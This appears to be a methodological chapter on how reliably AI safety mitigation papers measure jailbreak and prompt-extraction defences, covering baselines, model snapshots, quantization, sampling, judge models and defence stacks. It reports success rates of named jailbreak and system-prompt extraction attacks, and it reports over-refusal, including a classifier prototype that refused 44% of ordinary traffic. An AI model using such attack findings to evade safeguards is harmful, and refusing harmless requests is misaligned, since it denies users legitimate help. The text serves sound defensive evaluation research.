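To find out how often mitigation papers lack a baseline, auditors would first need to list the papers in each of the four subfields. Each list should cover a fixed period, include both preprints and conference papers, and contain only papers whose authors claim that their method reduced harmful behaviour. Papers that make only a level claim do not need a baseline, so they would have to be left out or counted separately. The auditors would then draw a random sample from each list.

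The number of papers depends on the margin of error. To estimate a share p to within a margin m with 95% confidence, the usual formula is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

The required sample size, n, is largest when p, the share of papers lacking a baseline, is 0.5. For a margin of 10 percentage points, n is then about 96 papers per subfield, or 384 in total. If only 10% of papers lacked a baseline, the same 96 would give a margin of about 6 points. A small subfield would need fewer papers because the sample would include a large share of it. If it had only 300 eligible papers, 73 would be enough for a 10-point margin, even with p at 0.5.

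With 96 papers per subfield, the margin of error on the difference between two subfields would be about 14 points, which is too wide to detect modest differences. The full version of Navaie's study would cover at least 30 papers across four research areas. If it stopped at 30, the same formula gives a margin of about 18 points overall and about 35 points within each area. Its areas also differ from these subfields, with no separate group for unlearning, steering or jailbreak defences.

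For each paper, coders would identify the main claim about the mitigation's effect, and then look for the evidence that belongs to that claim. A plain yes or no would hide too much. An author might report a baseline measured with a different number of tries, which is hardly better than none, or might be unable to measure one, as with a commercial model's own safeguards. The coding sheet could separate these cases:

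| Item | Counts as reported | Gets a code of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Same test on the same model without the mitigation | Different judge, settings or number of tries; figure copied from another paper; outsiders cannot measure it |
| Snapshot | Name and revision of an open model's file, or full ID and test dates for a hosted model | Details given for only some of the models |
| Sampling settings | Settings and number of responses per goal, or a statement that the provider fixed the settings | Settings given without the number of responses |
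| Uncertainty | Intervals or repeated runs for the change in the rate | Intervals for the defended model only |

Coders would also note whether they found each item in the paper, an appendix or the code. Unlearning papers would need an extra entry for a retrained reference, and steering papers would need one for a control direction.

Two people should code each paper without seeing each other's answers. This would take 768 readings, compared with 144 in the study of 72 security papers, although the reviewers there had nine problems to look for. The auditors should publish the raw agreement as well as kappa, because either number alone can mislead when one answer is much more common. Suppose two coders read 100 papers and each decides that 90 have a baseline. They agree on 85 papers with a baseline and 5 without, and disagree on the other 10. Their raw agreement is 90%, but two people who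 handed out those answers at random would agree 82% of the time. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved:

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The low agreement value reflects a real difficulty in judging whether a baseline is missing. At least one coder thought the baseline was missing in 15 papers, which are the papers the audit is about, but both coders thought so in only 5 of them.

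Coders would sometimes overlook a baseline that a paper reports and sometimes record one that it doesn't, and the first mistake is probably more common. If 10% of papers really lack a baseline and coders overlook one in ten of those that exist, the auditors will count 19% of papers as lacking one, nearly double the true figure. If 70% really lack one, the same error rate raises the figure only to 73%. Overlooked details therefore distort the result most where reporting is good. A language model could speed up the search for baselines, but a person should confirm every apparent omission before it is counted. The auditors could also ask the authors about apparent omissions.

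Auditors must also decide whether to name papers. Evertz and colleagues kept their findings anonymous to raise awareness rather than assign blame. Gringras and Salahshoor name only good examples in their article, but their online tool returns the results for any single paper in the audit. Publishing the codes would let authors correct mistakes and let other researchers calculate rates for groups that interest them. Such a calculation would have settled the question about the 38 security and safety papers. Auditors who worry about shaming authors could let them reply before publication.

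### What a count can miss

An auditor who reads only the paper will miss details that appear only in the code. Evertz and colleagues' published reviewing guidelines do not mention released code, so some of the 53 papers may have had an exact model ID in a configuration file. Navaie, by contrast, accepted anything the authors had linked to when scoring the eight influential papers. But code is weaker evidence than a statement in the paper, because authors may change a repository after publication, and a default temperature in a file does not prove that they used it for the published results. An auditor can reduce the uncertainty by recording which revision of the code they read.

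Audits also go out of date. The 72 security papers are from 2023 and 2024, before most models had a reasoning mode, and the medical studies that Ko and colleagues reviewed are from a similar period. Reporting seems to have improved somewhat since then. In the applied papers that Gringras and Salahshoor audited, the share that reported every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. What a paper needs to report has also changed. Some providers now refuse custom temperatures, so a paper that states no temperature may have left out a chosen setting or may have had no choice to report. A coder using the 2023 rules would count both as omissions.

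A missing detail also doesn't make a result wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor say they do not know whether any undisclosed setting would have changed a paper's conclusion. One team might forget to report the temperature in a careful experiment that anyone could replicate at any reasonable temperature. Another might report everything and still compare a best-of-50 rate with a one-shot rate. Good reporting makes the second team's mistake easier to find, so papers with known errors may well be among the better documented ones.

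Researchers could test whether omissions predict wrong results by repeating experiments from papers with and without omissions and comparing how often the results hold up. Navaie proposes such a study, using matched pairs of papers in which one follows good reporting practice and the other does not. Until someone carries it out, a count of omissions measures how many claims readers can check, but not how many are false.

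A missing baseline is more serious than a missing temperature, because it leaves no evidence of an effect to repeat.

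## Experiments that change the version, the sampling or the judge

An omitted detail matters most if changing it would change the result. Several teams have tested this by repeating a safety test with one detail changed and no mitigation added. Readers could mistake any resulting change in the success rate for a mitigation's effect if the results with and without the mitigation came from different set-ups. Authors who used the same set-up for both can still have a sound comparison even if they left out the details, but people who repeat the test or borrow its baseline risk being misled because they have to guess those details.

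### Snapshots of the same model

Evertz and colleagues measured how often different snapshots of OpenAI models leaked a secret key. They put the key in the model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and told the model to keep it confidential. They made 1,000 attempts to extract the key from each snapshot, spread evenly over 16 kinds of attack, at a temperature of 0.1. An attempt succeeded if the key appeared in the response, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion.

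| Model | Snapshots | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2023, January 2024 | 4.63%, 16.11% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023, June 2023 | 9.56%, 8.05% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023, January 2024, April 2024 | 1.81%, 2.13%, 2.31% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024, August 2024, November 2024 | 1.01%, 0.10%, 0.20% |

The newer (January) snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the key more than three times as often as the older (November) one. Assuming the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 9 to 14 percentage points. Suppose an author tests a filter on the November snapshot and takes the baseline from a paper that used the January one but called it only "GPT-3.5 Turbo". A filter that did nothing would appear to cut the success rate by 71%.

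The other three models varied much less between snapshots. Chance could explain the differences for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The highest GPT-4o rate is ten times the lowest, but the counts are about ten successes and one success. The experiment found one large snapshot effect among four models, all from 2023 or 2024. Leaking a key is also a different failure from helping with a harmful request, and the rates of the two may not vary together.

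A language model used as a judge can also change between snapshots. Evertz and colleagues reran a published method for detecting hateful posts, whose paper had named the model only as "GPT-4". The method caught 82% of the hateful posts with the June 2023 snapshot but 41% with a January 2024 preview snapshot. The newer model also flagged fewer than half as many posts overall, apparently because it had a higher threshold for calling something hate. If a jailbreak judge changed this much between the baseline and the test of a mitigation, the attack success rate could halve even if the tested model's behavior stayed the same.

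Even papers that share their code can be hard to reproduce. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a check of 85 papers from two 2024 conferences. Eighteen of the papers used OpenAI models and shared code or data. Only five of those shared enough to run, and none fully reproduced the published results. Baltes and colleagues say such studies are hard to repeat partly because a model can change while its version name stays the same, and partly because of random variation and undisclosed training details.

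### Precision and packaging of open models

Evertz and colleagues repeated the secret-key test on three open models, both unquantized and with the weights rounded to between 2 and 8 bits. They obtained two of the models from two distributors, Ollama and TheBloke. These are some of the success rates:

| Model and distributor | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Unquantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7b, Ollama | 69.52% | 15.49% | 14.29% | 18.21% |
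| CodeLlama 7b, TheBloke | 67.35% | 58.16% | 63.27% | 19.39% |
| Llama 2 7b, Ollama | 1.61% | 4.02% | 5.73% | 6.14% |
| Llama 2 7b, TheBloke | 13.88% | 29.59% | 6.64% | 11.22% |
| Llama 3.1 8b, Ollama | 32.33% | 16.87% | 10.04% | 21.18% |

The two unquantized versions of CodeLlama gave almost the same rate, but the two 8-bit versions differed by 49 points. Readers of a paper that specified only "CodeLlama 7b, 8-bit" would therefore not know which result to expect.

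Lower precision alone probably does not explain the 63.27%. Rounding weights to 8 bits usually changes a model's output only slightly, and the Ollama version became a little less likely to leak the key. The packages may have differed in other ways, such as how they separated the system prompt from the user's text, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. The table also does not support a simple rule that quantization makes models easier to attack, since the 2-bit Llama 2 from Ollama had the lowest rate of all. Evertz and colleagues present these experiments as illustrations, not as estimates of a typical effect. They still give anyone checking a paper a reason to use the exact file its authors used.

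### Temperature and random seeds

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how consistently models refuse the same request. Larsen sent four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) 876 plainly worded harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered each request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, producing 70,080 responses in total. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

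Larsen counts a request as flipped if its responses did not all receive the same label. At temperature 0, with five responses per request, an average of 7.8% of requests flipped across the models, ranging from 4.9% for Gemma to 12.0% for Qwen 3. At temperature 1.0, the average was 19.4% and the range was 12.6% to 23.6%.

This definition is broad, because one differing response out of five is enough to count as a flip, and so is a change from a refusal to a hedged answer. Across all 20 responses to each request, 24.9% of requests flipped on average. The figure fell to 17.8% when Larsen merged partial with full compliance, and to 11.4% when partial compliance counted as refusal. Most safety tests use only two labels, so the lower figures are closer to the flip rates they would measure. The share of flipped requests also depends on the number of responses, because extra responses can add a disagreement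 but never remove one.

With a flip rate of 19.4%, the attack success rate can still move by less than 19.4 points between runs, because some requests change from refusal to compliance while others change from compliance to refusal. If 10 of 100 requests had an even chance of success on each run and the other 90 never changed, two runs would typically differ by about 2 points, and rarely by more than 5. That difference could hide a small improvement, but not a fall from 80% to 4%.

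The effect also depends on the choice of requests. Among 112 requests that Larsen's keyword search classed as copyright-related, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the most common label. The share was 22% for hacking and zero for the 15 requests about self-harm. A test set with many requests for song lyrics or book passages would therefore give less repeatable results than one about self-harm, and would also be less informative about serious harm.

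For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single response had the same label as the majority of the five responses for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Sampling several responses therefore matters more at high temperatures. This is one reason to report the temperature even where it hardly affects the average, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' test of Llama 2.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output

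In Larsen's five runs at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text every time for only 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. The seed should have no effect at this temperature, because the model always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random.

The usual explanation is rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model adds millions of such numbers for each token.

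The order of addition can vary with server load. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change how the software splits up the sums. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites Thinking Machines Lab, which identified this dependence on batches as a primary reason most hosted models give varying output. The rounding differences are tiny and normally have no visible effect, but if two tokens are almost tied, they can decide which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so a response that would have opened with an apology may open with an answer.

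*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares token probabilities across processors and batch sizes. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely varied, but those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. A model will therefore keep refusing requests it is almost certain to refuse, but its response to a borderline request may change. The same variation affects random draws at higher temperatures, so a fixed seed does not guarantee identical output.

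*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how often batch size changes a safety result. The first experiment ran three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters at temperature 0, and 0.51% of the automated scorer's safety labels changed with the batch conditions. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real, since many of the others were still refusals, worded differently. That lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. In a larger experiment with 15 models, the automated rate ranged from zero to 2.39%.

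Kadadekar also tested the rounding explanation directly, on 55 cases where the label had changed before. With the standard software, 22 labels changed again, but no labels or text changed with routines designed to give the same result at any batch size. This is good evidence that rounding caused the changes in those cases, though all of them came from three very small models on one type of server.

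Larsen's 7.8% is much higher than 0.16%, but the two figures measure different things. Larsen compared five responses instead of two, used three labels, and relied on a judge that sometimes labeled identical text differently. This happened for 9 of the 154 requests where Qwen 2.5 had produced the same response five times. At least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1.0. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 would have removed some of this noise.

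### Different configurations of one attack

Many attacks have settings of their own, such as the wording of a template or the number of rounds. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers should report the success rate of every configuration they tried, not only the best one. They add two summary measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure shows how far the best configuration is from the average:

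Variant Sensitivity Measure = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

It is 0 if every configuration works equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage is the share of prompts on which at least one of the tested configurations succeeded. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal calculated both for two attacks, with 100 harmful prompts and three small open models:

| Attack and model | Configurations | Best | Mean | Sensitivity | Coverage |
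|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| Attack A, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Attack B, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Attack B, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Attack B, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Coverage exceeded the best single rate by 18 to 33 points because different configurations succeeded on different prompts. An author who tested a defence only against the best configuration of attack A on Mistral-7B might therefore report a fall in the success rate from 69% to zero, even though another configuration, which succeeded on 55% of the prompts without a defence, might still work as well as before.

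Maple, Kumar and Tapwal argue that the best single rate does not capture what an attacker can do by trying several configurations in turn. This is their reply to the objection that only the best rate matters because attackers will use whatever works best. To the objection that testing every configuration costs too much, they reply that authors need only report the ones they ran. Many authors already try several before choosing one.

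Both measures depend heavily on which configurations the researchers include. On Mistral-7B, most settings of attack B hardly worked, which pulled the mean down. The sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.19 when it is calculated only on the six configurations that shared the most effective value of one setting. Trying 36 configurations also means making 36 attempts, so some of the extra successes counted in coverage might also have appeared if the best configuration had been repeated 36 times. The experiment did not include that comparison. The measures are most useful for comparing a model with and without a mitigation on the same list of configurations.

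Nguyen and colleagues found that which attack looks stronger can depend on how many responses each is allowed. On Vicuna, one attack succeeded on 32% of goals with a single response per goal, while another reached 64% with up to 25. When both were limited to five responses, the first succeeded on 66% and the second on 16%. The change also cut the second attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. A defence paper that tests only "the strongest attack" might have chosen a different one under another limit.

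### Different judges on the same responses

Nguyen and colleagues also scored eight attacks on Qwen3-8B and two models from 2023, Vicuna and Llama 2. They used their keyword rule for refusal phrases, their classifier, and the judge with written scoring instructions, which is a larger Qwen3 model. These are the rates for 50 harmful requests per model:

| Test | Keyword rule | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
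|---|---|---|---|
| All eight attacks, three models | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Translation attack, three models | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Plain requests, Vicuna, one response | 30% | 4% | 24% |
| Plain requests, Llama 2, one response | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain requests, Llama 2, 100 responses | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The largest gap, 93 points, is for an attack that translates the request into another language. Nguyen and colleagues read the final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counts these responses as successful attacks because they contain no refusal phrase, even though they don't help the attacker.

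The judges may account for only part of that gap. The translation attack produced several responses per goal, and the keyword rule counted a goal if any of them passed. The classifier judged only one response per goal, which a separate scoring model had selected. The plain requests to Vicuna are a cleaner comparison because each goal had only one response, and the rate still varied from 4% to 30%.

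None of the three judges was consistently the strictest. For one attack, the classifier marked none of the 150 cases as successes, but the Qwen3 judge marked 56. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the judges systematically against human labels. For the 100-response test, they estimated informally that 42% of the goals had really been achieved. The Qwen3 judge's 50% was closest to that estimate. They report no significance tests and did not repeat the full experiment.

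*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of responses. Five of the judges use a general language model, and Mu used the same model for all five so that only their instructions and procedures differed. On the first set, which has 400 responses, accuracy was 92.3% for the best judge, JADES, and 88.3% for the HarmBench classifier. The second set is harder to label because none of its 330 responses is an outright refusal.

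Mu does not give the success rate that each judge would have reported, but for three of them it follows from the published accuracy and error figures on the second set:

| Source of labels | Successes out of 330 | Rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 22.1% | – |
| JADES | 77 | 23.3% | 95.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 80 | 24.2% | 93.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 85 | 25.8% | 85.5% |

These rates are within four points of the human figure. However, the JailbreakBench judge wrongly marked 30 responses as successful and missed 18 real successes, so its total is close partly because the errors offset each other. A mitigation that affected one kind of error more than the other would change how much they offset. The responses in both sets came from GPT-4o mini and older models.

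Language-model judges do not always agree this well. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares a trained classifier and three language-model judges on 596 responses with human labels. The classifier found 97.4% of the successful attacks, but 16.5% of the responses it flagged were not successful attacks. The language-model judges found between 6% and 65% of the successful attacks. If 40% of the responses were harmful, the classifier would report about 47% and the judge with the lowest detection rate about 3%.

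A judge's accuracy also depends on how researchers select the responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the HarmBench classifier was right for only 45% of one small model's responses to plain requests, in a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. This is consistent with the 88.3% that Mu found, because the sample contained only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the obvious refusals that any judge can label. Attackers who make thousands of attempts and keep whatever a judge flags will produce a similar sample. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest rate after a correction for false positives.

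Changing the judge can also reverse a comparison between two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a paper in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. In a mitigation paper, the same reversal would make a measured improvement appear as a harm.

### Size compared with the effect of a mitigation

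No survey appears to report how large a reduction in attack success mitigation papers typically claim, so we can only compare with individual results. At 200 attempts, the safeguards on Claude Opus 4.6 lowered the success rate of prompt injection by 21.5 percentage points. Changing the judge shifted the rate for plain requests to Vicuna by 26 points, and changing the distributor shifted the rate for 8-bit CodeLlama by 49. The two GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots differed by 11.5 points, about half the effect of those safeguards. A mismatch in any of these details could therefore hide a reduction of that size or create the appearance of one. A fall from 80% to 4% would be much harder to attribute to a mismatch, unless the judge or the number of attempts had changed.

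On this evidence, the judge and the number of responses per goal matter most. With the same Qwen3 judge, Llama 2 went from 0% with one response to 50% with 100. For an open model, the exact file comes next, because packaging can matter as much as the choice of judge. The snapshot of a hosted model made a large difference in only one case out of four, but it is easy to report. Temperature matters more for best-of-K rates than for one-shot rates. Batch size matters least, and users of hosted models can't control it.

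There is the least evidence for the models people use now, because nearly all the experiments used small open models or commercial models from 2024 and earlier. Most experiments changed one detail at a time, and none repeated the change with and without a mitigation. They therefore show how much the baseline changes but not how much the measured benefit changes. The baseline limits the possible benefit. For example, a filter could remove 12 points from the January 2024 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but at most 4.63 points from the November 2023 snapshot.

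## Refusal training and jailbreak defences under retesting

Researchers can get a baseline for a filter by switching it off and testing the same model again. Refusal training changes the model's weights and can't be switched off this way, so it needs a different baseline, which is usually harder to get.

### The model before safety training

One baseline for refusal training is the last checkpoint, or saved copy of the model's weights, from before that training began. Developers can compare it with the first checkpoint afterwards. This works when safety training is a separate stage. If developers mix refusals with other examples, such as helpful answers to ordinary questions, the earlier checkpoint has been trained on neither. It may follow instructions so poorly that it rarely gives a useful harmful answer, and its low attack success rate would then hide the effect of the refusals. A better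 baseline in that case is a model trained on the same data without the safety examples.

A helpful-only model, trained to follow instructions with little or no safety training, can serve the same purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared such a model with one that also had harmlessness training. The test prompts were a random 10% of those people had written while trying to break one of Anthropic's defended systems. The attack success rate was about 16% for the helpful-only model and about 14% for the model with harmlessness training.

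Two points is a small effect, but these prompts were a poor test of refusal training. The attackers had often changed their questions to get past the defences, which Sharma and colleagues think explains the low starting rate. A model trained to refuse harmful requests is less likely to refuse a question that no longer looks harmful. The comparison also isolates the effect of safety training only if Anthropic otherwise trained the two models alike.

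In a second test, Sharma and colleagues kept only attacks that had worked on a helpful-only model. The harmlessness-trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave harmful answers to 86% of them. Because of this selection, the helpful-only model's rate should be close to 100%, so harmlessness training probably lowered the rate by about 14 points. The training could have a much larger effect on plainly worded harmful requests than it had in either test.

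Outsiders rarely have access to a helpful-only model. If a model's weights are public, they may be able to use an "abliterated" copy instead, in which someone has removed the refusal behaviour while trying to keep the model's other abilities. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) used such copies to check a tool that scores models on safety. They ran originals and copies at three model sizes through eight Norwegian scenarios, ten times each. With every reliable combination of judge and simulated user, a randomly chosen run of the original had at least an 89% chance of a safer score than a randomly chosen run of the copy.

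The tool can therefore detect missing refusals. The experiment doesn't show that an abliterated copy behaves like a model that never had safety training, because the edit may leave some safety behaviour in place or damage other abilities. An author who uses such a copy as a baseline should say so.

### The previous model as a baseline

Authors without a matched baseline may compare a new model with its predecessor instead. But the new model has usually learned from different data and can do more. Suppose attacks succeed against the old model 20% of the time. Because the new model is more capable, they would succeed against it 40% of the time without safety training, but the training lowers this to 20%. A comparison with the old model shows no improvement, although the training halved the rate. The comparison can also overstate the effect of refusal training. If developers removed chemistry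 texts from the new model's data, it might fail to answer harmful questions that the old model could answer, even without refusal training.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how far safety tests measure general ability. The title is their term for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety tests. Scores on around half of the safety tests closely tracked capability. On a test of ethical knowledge, for example, the rank correlation was 82%, where 100% would mean identical rankings.

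On three sets of jailbreaks, by contrast, the correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks was between −28% and −43%, so the more capable models were, if anything, somewhat easier to jailbreak. This supports only part of the case against using a model's predecessor as its baseline. Greater capability alone probably wouldn't make a new model look safer on a jailbreak test, and it might hide some of a mitigation's benefit. The correlations describe a trend among models available in 2024, and a given pair of models may not follow it. They also don't separate the effect of refusal training from the effects of other changes between two models.

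Ren and colleagues mention a possible rule that safety methods be compared on the same model, but they doubt that researchers would keep to it. In earlier work on robustness, researchers had drifted away from measures that controlled for capability. Ren and colleagues would prefer tests that don't track capability. Such tests would make comparisons between different models fairer, but measuring the effect of refusal training would still require testing the same model without it.

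### Removing one defence at a time

The baseline for a defence around a model is the undefended model, tested with the same attacks, judge and number of tries. If developers stack several defences, this baseline shows the whole stack's effect, but not which parts are needed.

Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time without defences, and either of two filters alone would lower this to 10%. If both filters catch the same attacks, the rate with both is still 10%, and developers could remove either one without letting more attacks succeed. If they catch attacks independently, each lets through a fifth, and the rate with both is 50% × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%. Only tests with a filter removed can distinguish these cases. Three defences can be combined in eight ways, including none and all three. Researchers who can't test all eight can test the undefended model, the full stack, and the stack with each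 defence removed in turn, which takes five tests.

Sharma and colleagues added their defences one at a time. An input classifier, a model that screens prompts, cut the jailbreak success rate against the harmlessness-trained model from about 14% to 2%. An output classifier, which screens responses as the model writes them, cut it further to 0.5%. This 1.5-point drop doesn't measure the output classifier's full value, because the input classifier had already stopped most of the attacks that the output classifier might have caught.

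Luo and Han's results show that a defence's contribution can depend heavily on which other defences are in use. YuFeng-XGuard, a model that screens responses, reduced attack success by 15.8% on its own. When they added it to two other screening models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, the reduction rose only from 83.7% to 84.6%.

### Fifteen defences under one protocol

Luo and Han first ran 19 published attacks on six undefended models and chose five effective ones. They then measured how much each of their 15 defences reduced the quality of ordinary answers, and kept those that reduced it least. Next, they tested these defences against the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Finally, they combined the best defences of different kinds. They gave each attack the same number of tries with and without defences.

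These are the undefended success rates for the five attacks on five of the six models:

| Attack (tries per goal) | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive (15) | 100% | 100% | 2% | 9% | 44% |
| DSN (15) | 93% | 94% | 97% | 13% | 2% |
| Refusal suppression (5) | 94% | 92% | 19% | 38% | 8% |
| SequentialBreak (36) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 98% | 60% |
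| ReNeLLM (80) | 91% | 95% | 81% | 87% | 12% |

Without a defence, DSN succeeds 97% of the time on Llama 2 and 2% on Claude Sonnet 4, so a defence tested only against DSN could appear very effective on the first model and useless on the second. Some attacks did worse than no attack. Two well-known role-play prompts never succeeded on GPT-4o, although the plain requests succeeded 7% of the time, so those prompts could not be used to show that a defence for GPT-4o works.

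Luo and Han report each defence's effect as a relative reduction, averaged over the attacks:

relative reduction = (rate before − rate after) / rate before

This measure can mislead when starting rates differ. If one attack's success rate falls from 2% to zero and another's from 98% to 49%, the reductions are 100% and 50%, which average 75%. But the average success rate falls only from 50% to 24.5%, a reduction of 51%. This is hardly a problem on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, because all the starting rates are above 90%. The best of the recommended combinations achieves a 97.4% reduction, which means attacks still succeed on about 2% or 3% of the goals.

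One recommended combination has two models that screen prompts and two that screen responses. Luo and Han also tested each pair alone, which makes this a removal test:

| Defences in place | Reduction in attack success | Share of successes left |
|---|---|---|
| Both pairs | 94.6% | 5.4% |
| Prompt screening only | 82.3% | 17.7% |
| Response screening only | 83.7% | 16.3% |

Removing either pair roughly triples the number of successful attacks, so neither is redundant. Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success against undefended models, and acknowledge that they may have missed attacks that would work better against a particular defence. The reductions could therefore be smaller against an attacker who knows which filters are in place.

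The defences also reduced usefulness, which Luo and Han measured with AlpacaEval. In this test, a judge model compares each answer with a reference model's answer to the same request. The score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for length. Of the three recommended combinations, the two larger ones lowered the score by 7.8% to 9.2%, and the smallest lowered it by 9.6%. The largest also added 2.16 seconds to the average response time, while the second largest added 0.48 seconds.

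But these usefulness scores come from Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, and the reductions in attack success come from Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Readers therefore can't see the benefit and the cost on any one model. A later test on two newer models solves this problem. It used the same five attacks with 200 harmful goals, only 13.5% of which overlapped with the original 100:

| Model and combination | Reduction in attack success | Change in usefulness | Harmless prompts rejected |
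|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, largest | 100.0% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, second largest | 92.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, smallest | 90.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, largest | 96.3% | −0.5% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, second largest | 96.1% | −2.5% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, smallest | 84.8% | −10.1% | 1.2% |

The smallest combination rejected the fewest harmless prompts but lost the most usefulness on AlpacaEval. The prompts in the last column are harmless but look dangerous, whereas AlpacaEval consists of ordinary requests, so a defence can do well on one and badly on the other. A paper that reports only one of these measures may miss most of a defence's side effects.

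### Constitutional classifiers and their costs

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that papers on defences rarely examine over-refusal thoroughly. Many report only scores on tests of general ability, which a model can pass while refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous. Over-refusal also takes little compute to measure, since it requires only one response per prompt.

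Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype of Anthropic's classifiers, and estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. No participant reported a method that answered all ten target questions with at least half the detail that a helpful-only model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. The fall in the attack success rate from 14% to 0.5% was achieved by this prototype, which refused too many requests for any company to use it in a product.

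Sharma and colleagues then built more selective classifiers against requests about chemical weapons that also needed less computation. On 5,681 attacks of kinds absent from the training data, the success rate fell from 86% to less than 5%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They increased computation by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, which an average over all traffic can obscure because most users never ask about chemistry.

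Anthropic later redesigned the classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four systems. People tried to make each one answer eight harmful questions, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five:

| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
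|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

All four systems have classifiers, so this comparison has no undefended baseline. The final system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, about 0.5 per 100,000 attempts compared with 1.9 for the first, but its rate is based on a single vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence that the final system is more robust than the first is therefore weak, though there is strong evidence that it is much cheaper.

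The systems also guard different models, as happens when a model is compared with its predecessor. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little for the first two systems, because robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. The earlier results partly support this, since harmlessness training lowered the success rate by only 2 points and the classifiers lowered it by more than 13. But the guarded model's ability may matter, because an attack counts only if the answers are detailed enough. In another experiment by Cunningham and colleagues, two methods of disguising requests and answers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and 49% with the other. A more capable model might still give a useful answer under the same disguise. The target questions and rewards also changed between the second system and the third.

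Over-refusal fell or rose depending on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, a fall of 87%. The fall is only about 32% when the baseline is Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, which had a rate of 0.073%. The final system's rate was higher than those of the two intermediate systems.

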